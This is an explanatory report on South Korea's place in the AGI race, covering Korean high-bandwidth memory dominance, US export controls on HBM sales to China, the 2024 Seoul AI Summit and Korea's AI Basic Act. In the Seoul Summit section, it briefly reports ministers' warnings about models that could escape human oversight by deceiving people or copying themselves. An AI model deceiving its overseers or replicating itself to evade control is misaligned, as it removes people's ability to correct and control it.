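# South Korea's role in the AGI race: memory chips, export controls, safety rules and national models

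## High-bandwidth memory and the claim that Korea is indispensable

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, and the AGI race is the competition to build it first. American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead, followed by Chinese companies. The United States and China control over 90% of the world's computing power, according to *Governing AI in the Shadow of Giants* (Draudt-Véjares and Lee, 2026), an analysis from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. South Korea is a middle power, meaning an advanced economy outside those two that has some influence over AI, and its government wants the country to place third.

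South Korea needs both leaders in the AGI race, the United States and China. Its alliance with the United States has underpinned its security for seventy years, while its manufacturers trade heavily with China and belong to production networks there that they cannot fully leave. Yoon Suk-yeol, a conservative who took office as president in May 2022, moved closer to the United States. Lee Jae-myung won the June 2025 election after the Constitutional Court removed Yoon for declaring martial law. Lee has kept the alliance while seeking closer ties with other countries, including China.

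Nearly every leading AI accelerator (a processor for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs) needs high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. Two Korean companies, Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, make most of it. Claims that Korea is indispensable to advanced AI rest largely on that fact.

### How HBM works

HBM is made from DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. In a desktop computer, the DRAM chips sit on a separate board a few centimetres from the processor, connected to it by about a hundred data lines. An HBM maker thins the DRAM chips, stacks eight, twelve or more of them, and joins the layers with through-silicon vias, which are copper-filled holes that run vertically through the chips. The stack sits on a base die, a chip that links the memory to the processor. A packaging company, most often Taiwan's TSMC, then mounts several stacks right beside the processor on a thin,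 densely wired slab of silicon.

The gain comes more from the number of connections than from their speed. A stack of HBM3E, the fifth generation and the main product for most of 2026, has 1,024 data lines that run at up to 9.6 gigabits a second each, or about 1.2 terabytes a second in all. HBM4, the sixth generation, has 2,048 lines. Each line in Samsung's version runs at 11.7 gigabits a second, according to *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박, 2026) on the Korean news site iNews24. That is roughly 3 terabytes a second per stack.

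Memory bandwidth limits how fast a language model can produce text. The model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the processor has to read the model's weights, the numbers set during training. If the weights fill 100 gigabytes and the accelerator's memory delivers 8 terabytes a second, each reading takes 100 ÷ 8,000 = 0.0125 seconds, so a single user gets at most 80 tokens a second.

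A faster processor would not help. If each weight takes up one byte, the model has 100 billion weights. Each token requires one multiplication and one addition per weight, or about 200 billion operations. A processor that performs 4,000 trillion operations a second finishes that work in 0.05 milliseconds and spends the rest of the 12.5 milliseconds waiting for data.

Operators can get around part of this by serving many users together, so that each reading of the weights yields a token for every user, or by spreading a model over several accelerators to combine their bandwidth. But each extra user adds a stored record of their conversation, which takes up memory and must also be read by the processor. The workarounds therefore also raise demand for HBM.

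### Market shares and the 2026 shortage

Three companies share the high-bandwidth memory market. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50% in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18%. These are shares of revenue (Jie, 2026, *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix*), and they add up to 101% because of rounding. The two Korean companies together took about 83% of revenue, up from 79% in each of the previous four quarters.

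Published figures for Korea's share are usually higher, from about 85% to 95%, though even 85% is slightly above its share of recent revenue. The figures depend heavily on what people count. A revenue share weights each chip by its price, a bit share counts the amount of memory shipped regardless of price, and a capacity share counts what the factories could make. For SK Hynix, revenue and shipments gave similar shares in the second quarter of 2025. Counterpoint put it at 64% of revenue, and SK Hynix cites a Counterpoint figure of 62% of shipments. The bank UBS forecasts that in 2027 Samsung will have 41% of bits and SK Hynix 39%, a combined 80% for Korea. Emma Chanlett-Avery and Juliet Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, a US think tank, write that the two firms control "roughly 90%" of global supply, but do not specify a measure there.

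Samsung may already have overtaken SK Hynix in HBM revenue. 권 (2026) reported in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* that the research firm Bernstein estimated Samsung's HBM revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $8.7 billion and SK Hynix's at $7.6 billion. These estimates are rough because Bernstein based them on regional export statistics, not company accounts. Korea's total would be much the same either way, but its position in HBM consists of two firms that compete fiercely with each other.

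None of the suppliers can meet demand for HBM. In late October 2026 Samsung said that it had sold its entire HBM output for 2027. SK Hynix said that customers had effectively claimed its production through 2029, though that includes volumes still under negotiation. *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies* (Jie, 2026) reports that SK Hynix's customers want more than twice what it can ship. The market researcher TrendForce expects the average price of HBM to rise 121% in 2027, partly because buyers are moving to the more expensive HBM4.

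The shortage also affects ordinary DRAM, because all three makers favour HBM when they allocate factory capacity. *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, describes this trade-off and says SK Hynix's planned plants in Korea and the United States are unlikely to ease the shortage before late 2027.

SK Hynix's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 passed 100 trillion won (about $75 billion), more than four times that of a year earlier, with an operating margin of 80%. The company now has long-term agreements with 14 major customers. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted...*, sees the industry's boom and bust giving way, for now, to something steadier. Higher prices explain most of the growth. Revenue across the DRAM market rose 369% in a year, while the quarter's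 shipments in bits grew only about 4%, according to 박 (2026), in *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*. Buyers have won price caps in return for their long-term commitments. TrendForce estimates that these caps now cover about half of all DRAM purchases, according to 박 (2026), in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*.

### The Stargate agreements

Writers who call Korea indispensable often point to a deal that OpenAI (2025) announced on 1 October 2025. Samsung and SK Hynix would join Stargate, OpenAI's programme for building AI data centres, and would scale up production towards 900,000 DRAM wafer starts a month. (A wafer start is one silicon disc entering production, later to be cut into chips.) President Lee met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the chairmen of both Korean groups in Seoul before the announcement.

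The 900,000 wafers a month would be 40% of world DRAM capacity in 2025, based on a forecast of about 2.25 million cited by Tom's Hardware, a computing news site. SK Hynix described the same volume as more than double the industry's HBM capacity at the time, according to Sun (2025). Both comparisons can be true because HBM took up less than a fifth of DRAM wafers. But Jie points out that 900,000 was a production target and that OpenAI placed no binding order for it.

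Larger sums followed in July 2026, when President Lee hosted an AI summit in San Francisco. His policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, announced agreements worth $950 billion. Gulf News' *Samsung and SK hynix to supply AI memory chips* divides this into a planned five-year arrangement for SK Hynix to supply $750 billion of memory to Nvidia and others, and a $200 billion memorandum of understanding between Samsung and the American chip designer Broadcom. Here too the wording was soft, as the parties agreed to "pursue cooperation". The sold-out order books are better evidence of Korea's importance than either figure, because they record what customers will pay for now.

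### The case for indispensability

Kim Sung-han, Yoon's national security adviser in 2022 and 2023, makes the most sweeping version of the argument in CSIS's *AI Moment for the U.S.-ROK Alliance*. He thinks the race to AGI is the wrong one to watch. AGI has no agreed definition, and reaching it a few months before China would not guarantee the United States a strategic victory, since a technology changes the balance of power only once factories, armies and cities use it. America invents well but has let much of its manufacturing go, while China has the factories and spreads AI through them quickly. Kim calls Korea "an indispensable nation" because its memory chips, batteries, robots and nuclear plants can supply what America lacks.

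How much HBM matters depends largely on his premise about AGI. If a lead of a few months would fade, broad manufacturing strength matters a lot and HBM is only one of many things that count. If the first country to build AGI could use it to pull further ahead, winning depends on assembling the most computing power soonest. In that case HBM accounts for nearly all of Korea's importance, and batteries and shipyards matter much less.

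Darcie Draudt-Véjares and Seungjoo Lee defend a narrower claim, which they call embedded leverage. Korea gains access to American technology by aligning with the United States, and Korean firms then become part of the American AI industry at several levels. SK Hynix and Samsung supply Nvidia. Samsung's HBM4 passed Google's quality test for use in Google's AI chips in December 2025, and Hyundai plans to make humanoid robots in Georgia. American companies would find it hard to replace Korean partners in so many places, and Korea can hope to gain bargaining power from this.

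Draudt-Véjares and Lee say that being essential does not let Korea steer the larger power, and they describe its lead over competitors as a near-term one. They write of "potential future bargaining power" but offer no case in which Korea has used memory to change an American decision. The closest example is Nvidia's promise of 260,000 GPUs for Korea, which Nvidia had commercial reasons to make anyway.

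Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, proposes a much more aggressive plan in an essay. It assumes that American companies will probably build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and that the United States could then leave every other country behind. It therefore argues that middle powers, including South Korea, should strike a bargain while America still needs them to beat China. They would keep supplying chips in return for guaranteed access to America's frontier models, the most capable ones, on the same commercial terms as American companies. Forethought does not advise them to build frontier models themselves, because they would struggle to catch up.

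The bargain needs a threat behind it, so Forethought proposes that middle powers be ready to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. It concedes that this is well outside what governments would consider today. It also proposes that they later demand kill switches on American data centres, in case Washington takes the chips and then breaks its word. Korea would find it especially hard to make the threat to sell to China credible, because US export rules already restrict HBM sales to China and the US defends Korea against the North.

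### Does holding a chokepoint give a country leverage?

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain with so few suppliers that they could hold up everyone who depends on it. The best test of whether chokepoints help middle powers comes from the Netherlands. The Dutch company ASML makes all of the world's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on advanced chips. For *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan, a former policy lead at the UK AI Security Institute who publishes under a first name, interviewed senior former American and Dutch officials about the talks of 2022 to 2024, in which Washington pressed the Dutch to stop ASML from selling older but still advanced machines to China.

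The Dutch gave way. The United States could have used the foreign direct product rule, which lets it control goods that foreign companies make with American technology or software. Officials held off for a time, mostly because President Biden's team valued its alliances. None of the former American officials cited fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for waiting. This is a single case, and retired negotiators have some incentive to play down any worry they felt. Still, ASML's monopoly is more complete than anything Korea has, and it seems to have given the Dutch very little leverage.

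Dylan concludes that a middle power has leverage only if the leading power cannot easily find a substitute for its supply, a cutoff would hurt the leading power more than the middle power, and the middle power can withstand any response from the leading power.

Buyers have few substitutes for Korean high-bandwidth memory for now. The obvious alternative is the American company Micron, but it has 18% of the market and would have to grow more than fivefold to replace Korean output. It has little room to do so quickly. *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources as saying that memory makers had finished much of their negotiation over 2027 capacity by August 2026. Customers also cannot simply swap one supplier's stacks for another's. Even SK Hynix had trouble matching HBM4's data signals, which delayed customer approval, according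 to TrendForce. These barriers protect Korea for as long as it takes to build new factories. If Korea openly exploited the shortage, Washington would have a strong reason to pay for more factories in the United States.

The leverage from the shortage also belongs first to Samsung and SK Hynix, which have used it commercially, to get higher prices and longer contracts. To use it, the Korean government would have to make the companies withhold chips that they have already promised to their best customers. Seoul can require permits for exports of strategic goods, and Draudt-Véjares and Lee credit it with an unusual capacity to coordinate with the big business groups, but they have in mind a state and companies that want the same thing. Those interests can diverge, as they did in the Netherlands. ASML rushed machines to China in 2023 while the Dutch government was promising restraint, and by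 one American official's account, ASML's chief executive blamed the government when Washington complained.

The argument looks weakest on retaliation, because it is hard to see how Korea would win an escalating dispute with the United States. A cutoff of Korean HBM would severely damage the United States by stalling much of its AI build-out, but Korea would also lose the customers behind its most profitable industry. Washington could also respond in many other areas. It stations troops in Korea, can impose tariffs that hurt Korean carmakers, and issues the licences both memory companies need to bring equipment into their plants in China. Draudt-Véjares and Lee themselves warn that Korea could end up trapped in the American system, or without a reliable partner if Washington pulls back from the region.

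Korea depends on foreign suppliers to make its memory chips. Samsung and SK Hynix print their most advanced DRAM with ASML's machines, whose light source comes from San Diego, and Japanese companies supply many of the specialised chemicals. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened its export rules on three of these materials. Korean factories kept running, and Seoul funded domestic replacements until Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. Korean officials therefore know from experience that restricting a critical export also pushes customers to find substitutes.

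HBM is of little use until someone attaches it to a processor, and TSMC does most of that work. TSMC also makes the base die for SK Hynix's HBM4, while Samsung makes its own. Nvidia is the largest buyer of HBM, and its plans affect how much its suppliers can sell. 권 notes that when Nvidia changed the production schedule for Rubin, its accelerator with HBM4, the volumes its memory suppliers could expect to ship changed too. Nvidia also depends on these suppliers, since it cannot ship Rubin without memory. But it can make the three suppliers compete for its orders, and the two in Korea compete hardest.

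### Korean doubts about relying on memory

Some Koreans object to building the country's position on components. Advocates of sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country develops and controls itself, argue that without its own models Korea would depend on American or Chinese developers however many chips it sold. A supplier of parts has no say in how a model behaves or who may use it. An opinion piece in The Korea Times (2026) also looks beyond chips, but it predicts that power will go to those who design, finance and operate AI infrastructure, from data centres to ports. It advises middle powers to keep room for manoeuvre instead of copying what the United States and China can do.

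Those who favour working inside the American system reply that the two great powers may already have settled the contest over general-purpose models. They see these models as a starting point and think Korea has better prospects in what others build on top of them, especially robots and factory automation. SK Hynix told investors that rivals cannot copy its lead in yield, quality and customer trust "in a short period of time", though Samsung gained 12 points of market share in the quarter SK Hynix was reporting on. Even Kim, despite his confidence, wants Korea to offer the United States nuclear power and shipbuilding as well as memory.

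The Korean government has not chosen between these views. It funds domestic models, while Korean chipmakers sell as much memory as they can produce to the American firms that those models would have to compete with.

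## US controls on selling high-bandwidth memory to China

Since 31 December 2024, Samsung and SK Hynix have needed the US government's permission to ship high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to nearly any Chinese customer, even when they make every part of it in Korea. The US government also decides which American machines the two firms may install in their Chinese factories.

### The December 2024 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued the HBM rule on 2 December 2024 and gave exporters until the end of the month to comply. Earlier rules had restricted AI processors and the machines that make them, but not the memory. The rule's text, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), states that the aim was to slow China's efforts to make its own AI chips, which relied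 on imported HBM.

The rule covers memory according to its "memory bandwidth density":

density = bandwidth of the stack (gigabytes per second) ÷ area of the stack (square millimetres)

High-bandwidth memory needs a licence if its bandwidth density is above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. BIS set the limit on density rather than bandwidth because a chip designer could get around a bandwidth limit at little extra cost by using more stacks that were smaller and slower.

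HBM3E delivers about 1,229 gigabytes a second per stack, and a stack measures roughly 11 by 11 millimetres, or 121 square millimetres. Its bandwidth density is therefore about 1,229 ÷ 121 ≈ 10.2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, five times the threshold of 2. BIS gives no stack areas, and The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* criticised the omission because the calculation can't be checked without them. But the exact area hardly matters here, since a stack would have to cover more than 600 square millimetres to bring the density down to the threshold.

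Older generations exceed the threshold too. HBM2E, two generations earlier, comes to about 460 ÷ 110 ≈ 4.2, and the original HBM2 to about 256 ÷ 92 ≈ 2.8. BIS wrote that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold.

HBM2 may still qualify for a license exception for stacks with a memory bandwidth density below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. HBM2E and everything newer exceeds that limit. The supplier must have its headquarters in the United States or a listed partner country, such as South Korea, and must sell directly to the company designing the chip and ship directly to the company packaging it. The finished chip generally has to stay below the American limits for AI processors. If a Chinese company does the packaging, it must send the finished chips back to the supplier, which counts the stacks. Any discrepancy of more than 1% must be explained, or reported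 to BIS within 60 days.

Other sales need a licence, and BIS presumes it will refuse one if the buyer or its parent company is headquartered in China. It presumes it will approve sales to foreign companies that operate there. A Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by taking delivery abroad, because the seller also needs a licence if it knows the buyer is Chinese-owned.

BIS can apply these controls to Korean chips without Seoul's agreement because Samsung and SK Hynix use American machines throughout their factories. It does this through the foreign direct product rule, the power that Washington held in reserve against the Dutch. In a parallel rule on chipmaking equipment, BIS presumes that every integrated circuit, wherever it was made, has passed through at least one American tool. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) describes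 the result as "de facto compliance" by other countries. In the equipment rules, BIS exempted Japan, the Netherlands and some thirty other countries that it trusted to run their own controls, but not South Korea.

Finished accelerators with HBM already mounted fall under separate rules for AI processors, so Korean memory can still reach China lawfully inside an American product. In April 2025 the US government stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weakened accelerator designed for the Chinese market, and in July it reversed that decision. Each decision also determined whether the HBM in the H20 could go to China.

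### Lost sales and Seoul's response

Samsung had much more to lose than SK Hynix. Reuters reported in August 2024 that China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of that year. Chinese firms, including Huawei, were stockpiling Samsung's memory ahead of the expected controls, and most of what they bought was HBM2E. SK Hynix sold most of its HBM to Nvidia, so the rule cost it little.

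Samsung's share of world HBM shipments then fell from 41% in the second quarter of 2024 to 17% a year later, according to Counterpoint. The China rule explains only part of this drop, because Samsung's HBM3E was also failing Nvidia's quality tests. Samsung has since recovered and sold out without Chinese buyers. As The Next Platform predicted in 2024, the memory that China could not buy went to Nvidia, AMD and other makers of AI chips. A growing share of Korea's chip exports now goes to Taiwan, where TSMC packages the HBM (Wang, 2026, *South Korean chip exports increasingly flow to Taiwan for TSMC packaging*).

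Seoul did not contest the rule. The trade ministry said it expected little effect on Korean companies and would keep consulting Washington. Yoon declared martial law the day after BIS issued the rule, and the crisis that followed left little room for a trade dispute, though his government was close to Washington in any case. Under Lee, Seoul has negotiated over how American controls apply to Korean firms instead of challenging Washington's right to impose them.

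### Licences for Korean factories in China

Samsung has a large factory in Xi'an and SK Hynix has two, in Wuxi and Dalian. The Wuxi plant makes DRAM, while the other two make NAND, which keeps data when the power is off and stores files in phones and data centres. Neither firm makes HBM in China. But the factories need new machines and spare parts, many of them American, which gives Washington a second source of leverage over the companies.

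When the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, it exempted foreign-owned factories. In 2023 the Commerce Department made the exemption more secure by expanding the factory owners' status as "validated end users", which gave them standing permission to receive approved equipment without a licence for each shipment. The Trump administration called the arrangement a "Biden-era loophole" and announced in August 2025 that it would end the permission, which lapsed at the end of that year.

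Annual licences replaced it. Nam (2026), in *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*, reports that these licences limit quantities and allow equipment to keep the factories running, but not to upgrade their technology or expand their capacity. The effect grows over several years. Memory makers cut their costs by moving to denser designs every couple of years, so a factory that cannot upgrade slowly becomes uncompetitive even if all its machines work. The firms must also apply to the US government again each year, which gives American officials a chance to ask for something in return.

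### Dalian and New York

SK Hynix tried to make such a trade in 2026. It had agreed in 2020 to buy Intel's Dalian factory and storage business for $9 billion, and took control shortly before the American restrictions began. It runs much of that business through Solidigm, a California-based subsidiary. Solidigm planned to spend about $45 billion on two NAND factories in Marcy, New York, and perhaps $100 billion over time. In return it wanted licences to install more American equipment at the Dalian factory, arguing that the extra production would help pay for the New York factories.

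In late August, Solidigm's executives met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls. A person familiar with the talks said both officials seemed excited about the investment. Nearly ten meetings followed, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). But in late October, Kessler repeated that the United States did not want more American tools going to China to expand or upgrade production.

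Much of the disagreement was about an empty cleanroom at Dalian. SK Hynix said it would only install machines in the existing room, while American officials thought this might expand capacity. The company also needed the Treasury Department to waive separate limits on investment in China, and the Treasury was waiting for the Commerce Department. Leland Miller, a member of a congressional commission on China, thought only the White House could settle the matter.

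Solidigm dropped the New York plan in early December. Reuters' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026) reports that Washington had not granted the licences by 4 December. A spokesperson for New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, blamed the Trump administration. *Solidigm won’t build chip plant Near Utica* (Gorbman, 2026) reports that local officials had hoped for several thousand jobs. Solidigm says it is still considering sites around the world and has not made a decision.

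The licence was probably not the only reason. NAND prices fell across all product lines in November, and TrendForce expects supply to exceed demand in 2027, after Chinese cloud companies cut their orders. One of Reuters' sources on the decision said the slowdown had contributed. SK Hynix had also shelved a plan to list Solidigm on an American stock exchange, which could have helped pay for the factories. Solidigm might therefore have delayed its New York plans even with the licences.

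Washington wants Korean firms to build more in America and less in China, and Lee (2026), in *SK Hynix’s China plans pose test for US semiconductor investment goals*, sees a growing conflict between the two goals. Lee (2026) goes further in an Asia Times opinion piece, *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, arguing that the United States needs Korean chipmakers for its industrial plans to work. The outcome gives some support to both, since the United States lost a very large investment, but American officials knew they were risking it and still withheld the licences. SK Hynix was also bargaining over NAND, where it has several competitors and prices were falling, so the episode does not show how Washington would respond if the company's HBM were at stake.

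### Do the controls work?

Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips, does not have enough HBM. It has told some customers that its next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT, will run largely on memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to an investigation by the technology news site The Information, summarised in *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026). Huawei has also asked some of these customers to find the memory themselves, which it would have little reason to do if it had a reliable supplier.

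The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* describes how smugglers use intermediaries in other Asian economies to get Korean HBM into China despite the ban. It treats the trade as an example of how easily the American restrictions can be evaded. Samsung and SK Hynix said they comply with the export rules, and SK Hynix said it had not supplied Huawei since 2020.

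How much HBM arrives this way is unknown. Stan quotes TechRadar's objection that the account relies on anonymous dealers and gives no shipment volumes, seizures or company names. A broker in Shenzhen said that one unit of HBM3E now costs about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. At that price, eight stacks, the number in Nvidia's latest accelerators, would cost about $32,000. That would make smuggled HBM a poor choice for mass production, but not for a smaller number of chips that a buyer badly wants.

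The price reflects a worldwide shortage of HBM as well as the controls. *삼성·SK HBM, 중국서 4000달러에 거래"…미국 수출통제 뚫은 밀수 시장* (한, 2026) also links the trade to the shortage of memory for AI chips. Without the rule, Chinese buyers would still be paying much more than a year ago, but they could sign long-term contracts with Samsung and SK Hynix, as American companies have.

China's main hope for a domestic supply is its largest DRAM maker, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT). In August 2026 CXMT was producing small quantities of HBM3E, which could ease one of the main limits on Chinese AI chips, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. By late October CXMT planned to start regular production, although as little as 20% of its output was usable, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). Popa's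 *CXMT to start AI memory production* (2026) puts CXMT's yield, the share of its chips that work, at 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. CXMT therefore has to start 2.3 to 3.5 times as many chips as SK Hynix for each one that works.

The December 2024 rule is probably one reason for the gap. Besides the memory itself, BIS restricted the machines that etch the deep holes for through-silicon vias, the vertical connections inside a stack, and the machines that thin the back of the wafer to expose them. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) notes that CXMT is trying to expand but cannot freely import critical equipment. Poor yields are also normal for a newcomer, as Samsung's own trouble with HBM3E suggests, so equipment cannot explain the whole gap.

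According to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026), no Chinese company was making HBM in volume in late November. Huawei ships chips with HBM that it presents as its own, but it has not named the manufacturer. The controls therefore appear to have held back China's production of AI chips, but they have not stopped it, and CXMT's low yields are likely to improve with practice.

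### What Korea gains and loses

Supporters can argue that the controls serve Korea as well as the United States. China's leaders have wanted a self-sufficient chip industry for decades, as BIS points out, so CXMT would have tried to make HBM whatever Washington did. Denying it the best machines gives Samsung and SK Hynix more time to stay ahead. Chinese competition threatens both companies. CXMT's share of the whole DRAM market nearly doubled in a year to 9% in the third quarter of 2026, and another Chinese company, Yangtze Memory Technologies, is already a strong competitor in NAND.

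The ban on selling HBM to China helps CXMT, while the limits on equipment hold it back. If Chinese chip designers could buy Korean stacks, few would choose CXMT's, and CXMT would find it hard to justify a production line that scraps most of what it makes. Under the ban, those designers have no other supplier, so CXMT can charge prices that cover a great deal of waste. Chipmakers raise their yields largely by producing in volume and correcting what goes wrong, so these customers are in effect paying for CXMT to learn. Korea would be better off, at least commercially, with the equipment controls alone, but Washington would then lose its most direct means of slowing Huawei.

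For now the controls cost Korea little revenue, because Samsung and SK Hynix can sell every HBM stack they make to other customers, but that could change quickly. In NAND, a rally that began in late 2025 ended within a year, and cancelled orders from Chinese customers contributed to the gloomy forecast. If HBM demand weakened in the same way, the Korean firms would want to sell to China again, but CXMT might already be established there.

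They would also need American permission to return. Korea could avoid the foreign direct product rule only by making HBM without American tools, and neither Samsung nor SK Hynix could replace those tools soon.

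## Korea as a maker of AI safety rules: the Seoul Summit and the AI Basic Act

South Korea has more freedom to write rules for AI than to decide who buys its memory chips. In May 2024 it co-hosted a summit at which leading AI companies made voluntary safety promises. Its general AI law, the AI Basic Act, took effect in January 2026 and applies to foreign companies as well as Korean ones.

### The Seoul Summit

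The summit of 21–22 May 2024 was the second in a series that Britain had begun six months earlier at Bletchley Park. President Yoon and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, chaired a video meeting of leaders on the first day, and ministers met in Seoul on the second.

The leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration, according to the summit texts reproduced in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The declaration is not binding and treats safety, innovation and inclusivity as connected goals. In an annex, the signatories said they wanted a network of AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. The institutes would share information about models and develop tests together.

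The ministers' statement had more signatories (27 countries and the EU) and was more specific about the dangers. It warned of models that could help terrorists make chemical or biological weapons, and of models that could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. Ministers also hoped to propose thresholds for severe risk before the next summit, in France.

CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* counts the safety institutes among the meeting's achievements. Britain had established the idea of a safety institute, and the summit turned it into a joint effort by several countries. Korea opened its own institute that November. But CSIS sees some merit in the complaint that adding innovation and inclusivity to the agenda diluted the focus on safety. Attendance was also lower than at Bletchley.

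### What the companies promised

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Samsung and Naver, Korea's largest internet company, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the summit. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the French summit in February 2025. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, under *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

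Under the main commitment, a company sets thresholds at which risks would become intolerable, for example if a model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. It then tests how close its models come to those thresholds and adds protections, such as changing a model's behaviour or guarding its weights against theft. The company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the remaining risk is still above a threshold.

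Under the commitments, each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and judges whether a model has crossed them. Companies can withhold sensitive commercial information from the public, and the commitments contain no penalties.

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an American organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies that had published safety frameworks. Twenty had signed the Seoul commitments by then. METR's list included Naver but not Samsung.

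Some companies have since loosened their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training whenever its safeguards fell short, and adopted narrower conditions for pausing that depend partly on its position relative to competitors. The Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they publicly explain why, but a safeguard that depends on what rivals do is hard to reconcile with a promise not to build a model that is too dangerous.

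### The three sets of duties in the AI Basic Act

The National Assembly merged 19 bills into the AI Basic Act and passed it on 26 December 2024, three weeks after Yoon declared martial law. The Act had overwhelming support from both main parties, Choi notes in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*. Much of the Act promotes the AI industry, but it also places duties on companies that provide high-impact AI, generative AI or very large models.

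High-impact AI means a system that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and that operates in a listed area. CSET's translation of the law, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists ten areas, including energy, medical devices, nuclear facilities, school assessment, and decisions about individuals such as hiring and loans. The government can add others by decree.

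Companies must check before launch whether their system counts as high-impact. Under the ministry's guidelines, according to Andrew Eichen in an article for the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a company first asks whether the system operates in a listed area, then whether its effects could be significant. A system generally isn't high-impact if a person with proper authority really reviews its output and makes the final decision. If that person merely approves its recommendations, the system is more likely to count as high-impact.

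Providers of high-impact AI must have plans for managing risks, explaining results and protecting users. They must also keep records for five years and assign people to supervise the system. But *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the government thought no service in Korea qualified as high-impact. The government gave highly autonomous cars as a possible future case.

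The rules for generative AI affect many more companies. Providers must tell users in advance that a product uses generative AI and must label its output. A chatbot can show the label on its screen, but a file that users can download needs its own label. That label can be a hidden, machine-readable mark if the provider also tells the user once that AI made the content. Deepfakes (realistic synthetic images, video or sound) always need a label that people can notice.

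The third set of duties covers very large models. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), from a Korean law firm, gives the enforcement decree's three tests, and a model must meet all of them:

- its training used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer;
- it uses state-of-the-art technology;
- it is likely to have widespread and significant effects on fundamental rights.

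The developer of such a model must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for handling safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. According to Eichen's account of the decree and guidelines, the deadline is three months for the documents and 24 hours for reporting a safety incident. A company that retrains at least a third of someone else's model may have the same duties.

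Officials called these safety duties a world first. Korea may be the first country to adopt them nationally, but the EU's rules for general-purpose models had already taken effect in August 2025.

### Which models the threshold reaches

Developers can estimate training compute with a common rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, about two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. A model with 200 billion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, just over a third of the Korean threshold. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, only those parameters count.

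The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Korean threshold, so this example would exceed the EU threshold but fall well below Korea's. In January 2026 the Korean government believed that no model anywhere met its criteria. That is debatable on compute, since the research institute Epoch AI had estimated about 5 × 10²⁶ operations for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, though the model might still fail one of the other two tests. Developers rarely publish their own figures, so outside estimates are uncertain.

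Training compute is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. With more efficient training methods, a developer can build a more capable model that stays below 10²⁶, and the safety duties will not apply however dangerous it is. The other two tests cannot extend the duties to such a model, because they only narrow the group that the compute test selects.

### Investigations, fines and the grace period

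Article 40 lets the ministry demand documents, inspect companies and order them to correct violations or suspend what they are doing. The ministry added the provision in a single day in November 2024, while a parliamentary subcommittee was considering the bill, according to the business newspaper Asia Economy. The provision soon became one of the most disputed parts of the law. Asia Economy's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* reports that startups feared one investigation could cripple them. The ministry agreed to skip investigations when it already has enough evidence or when someone complains for personal gain.

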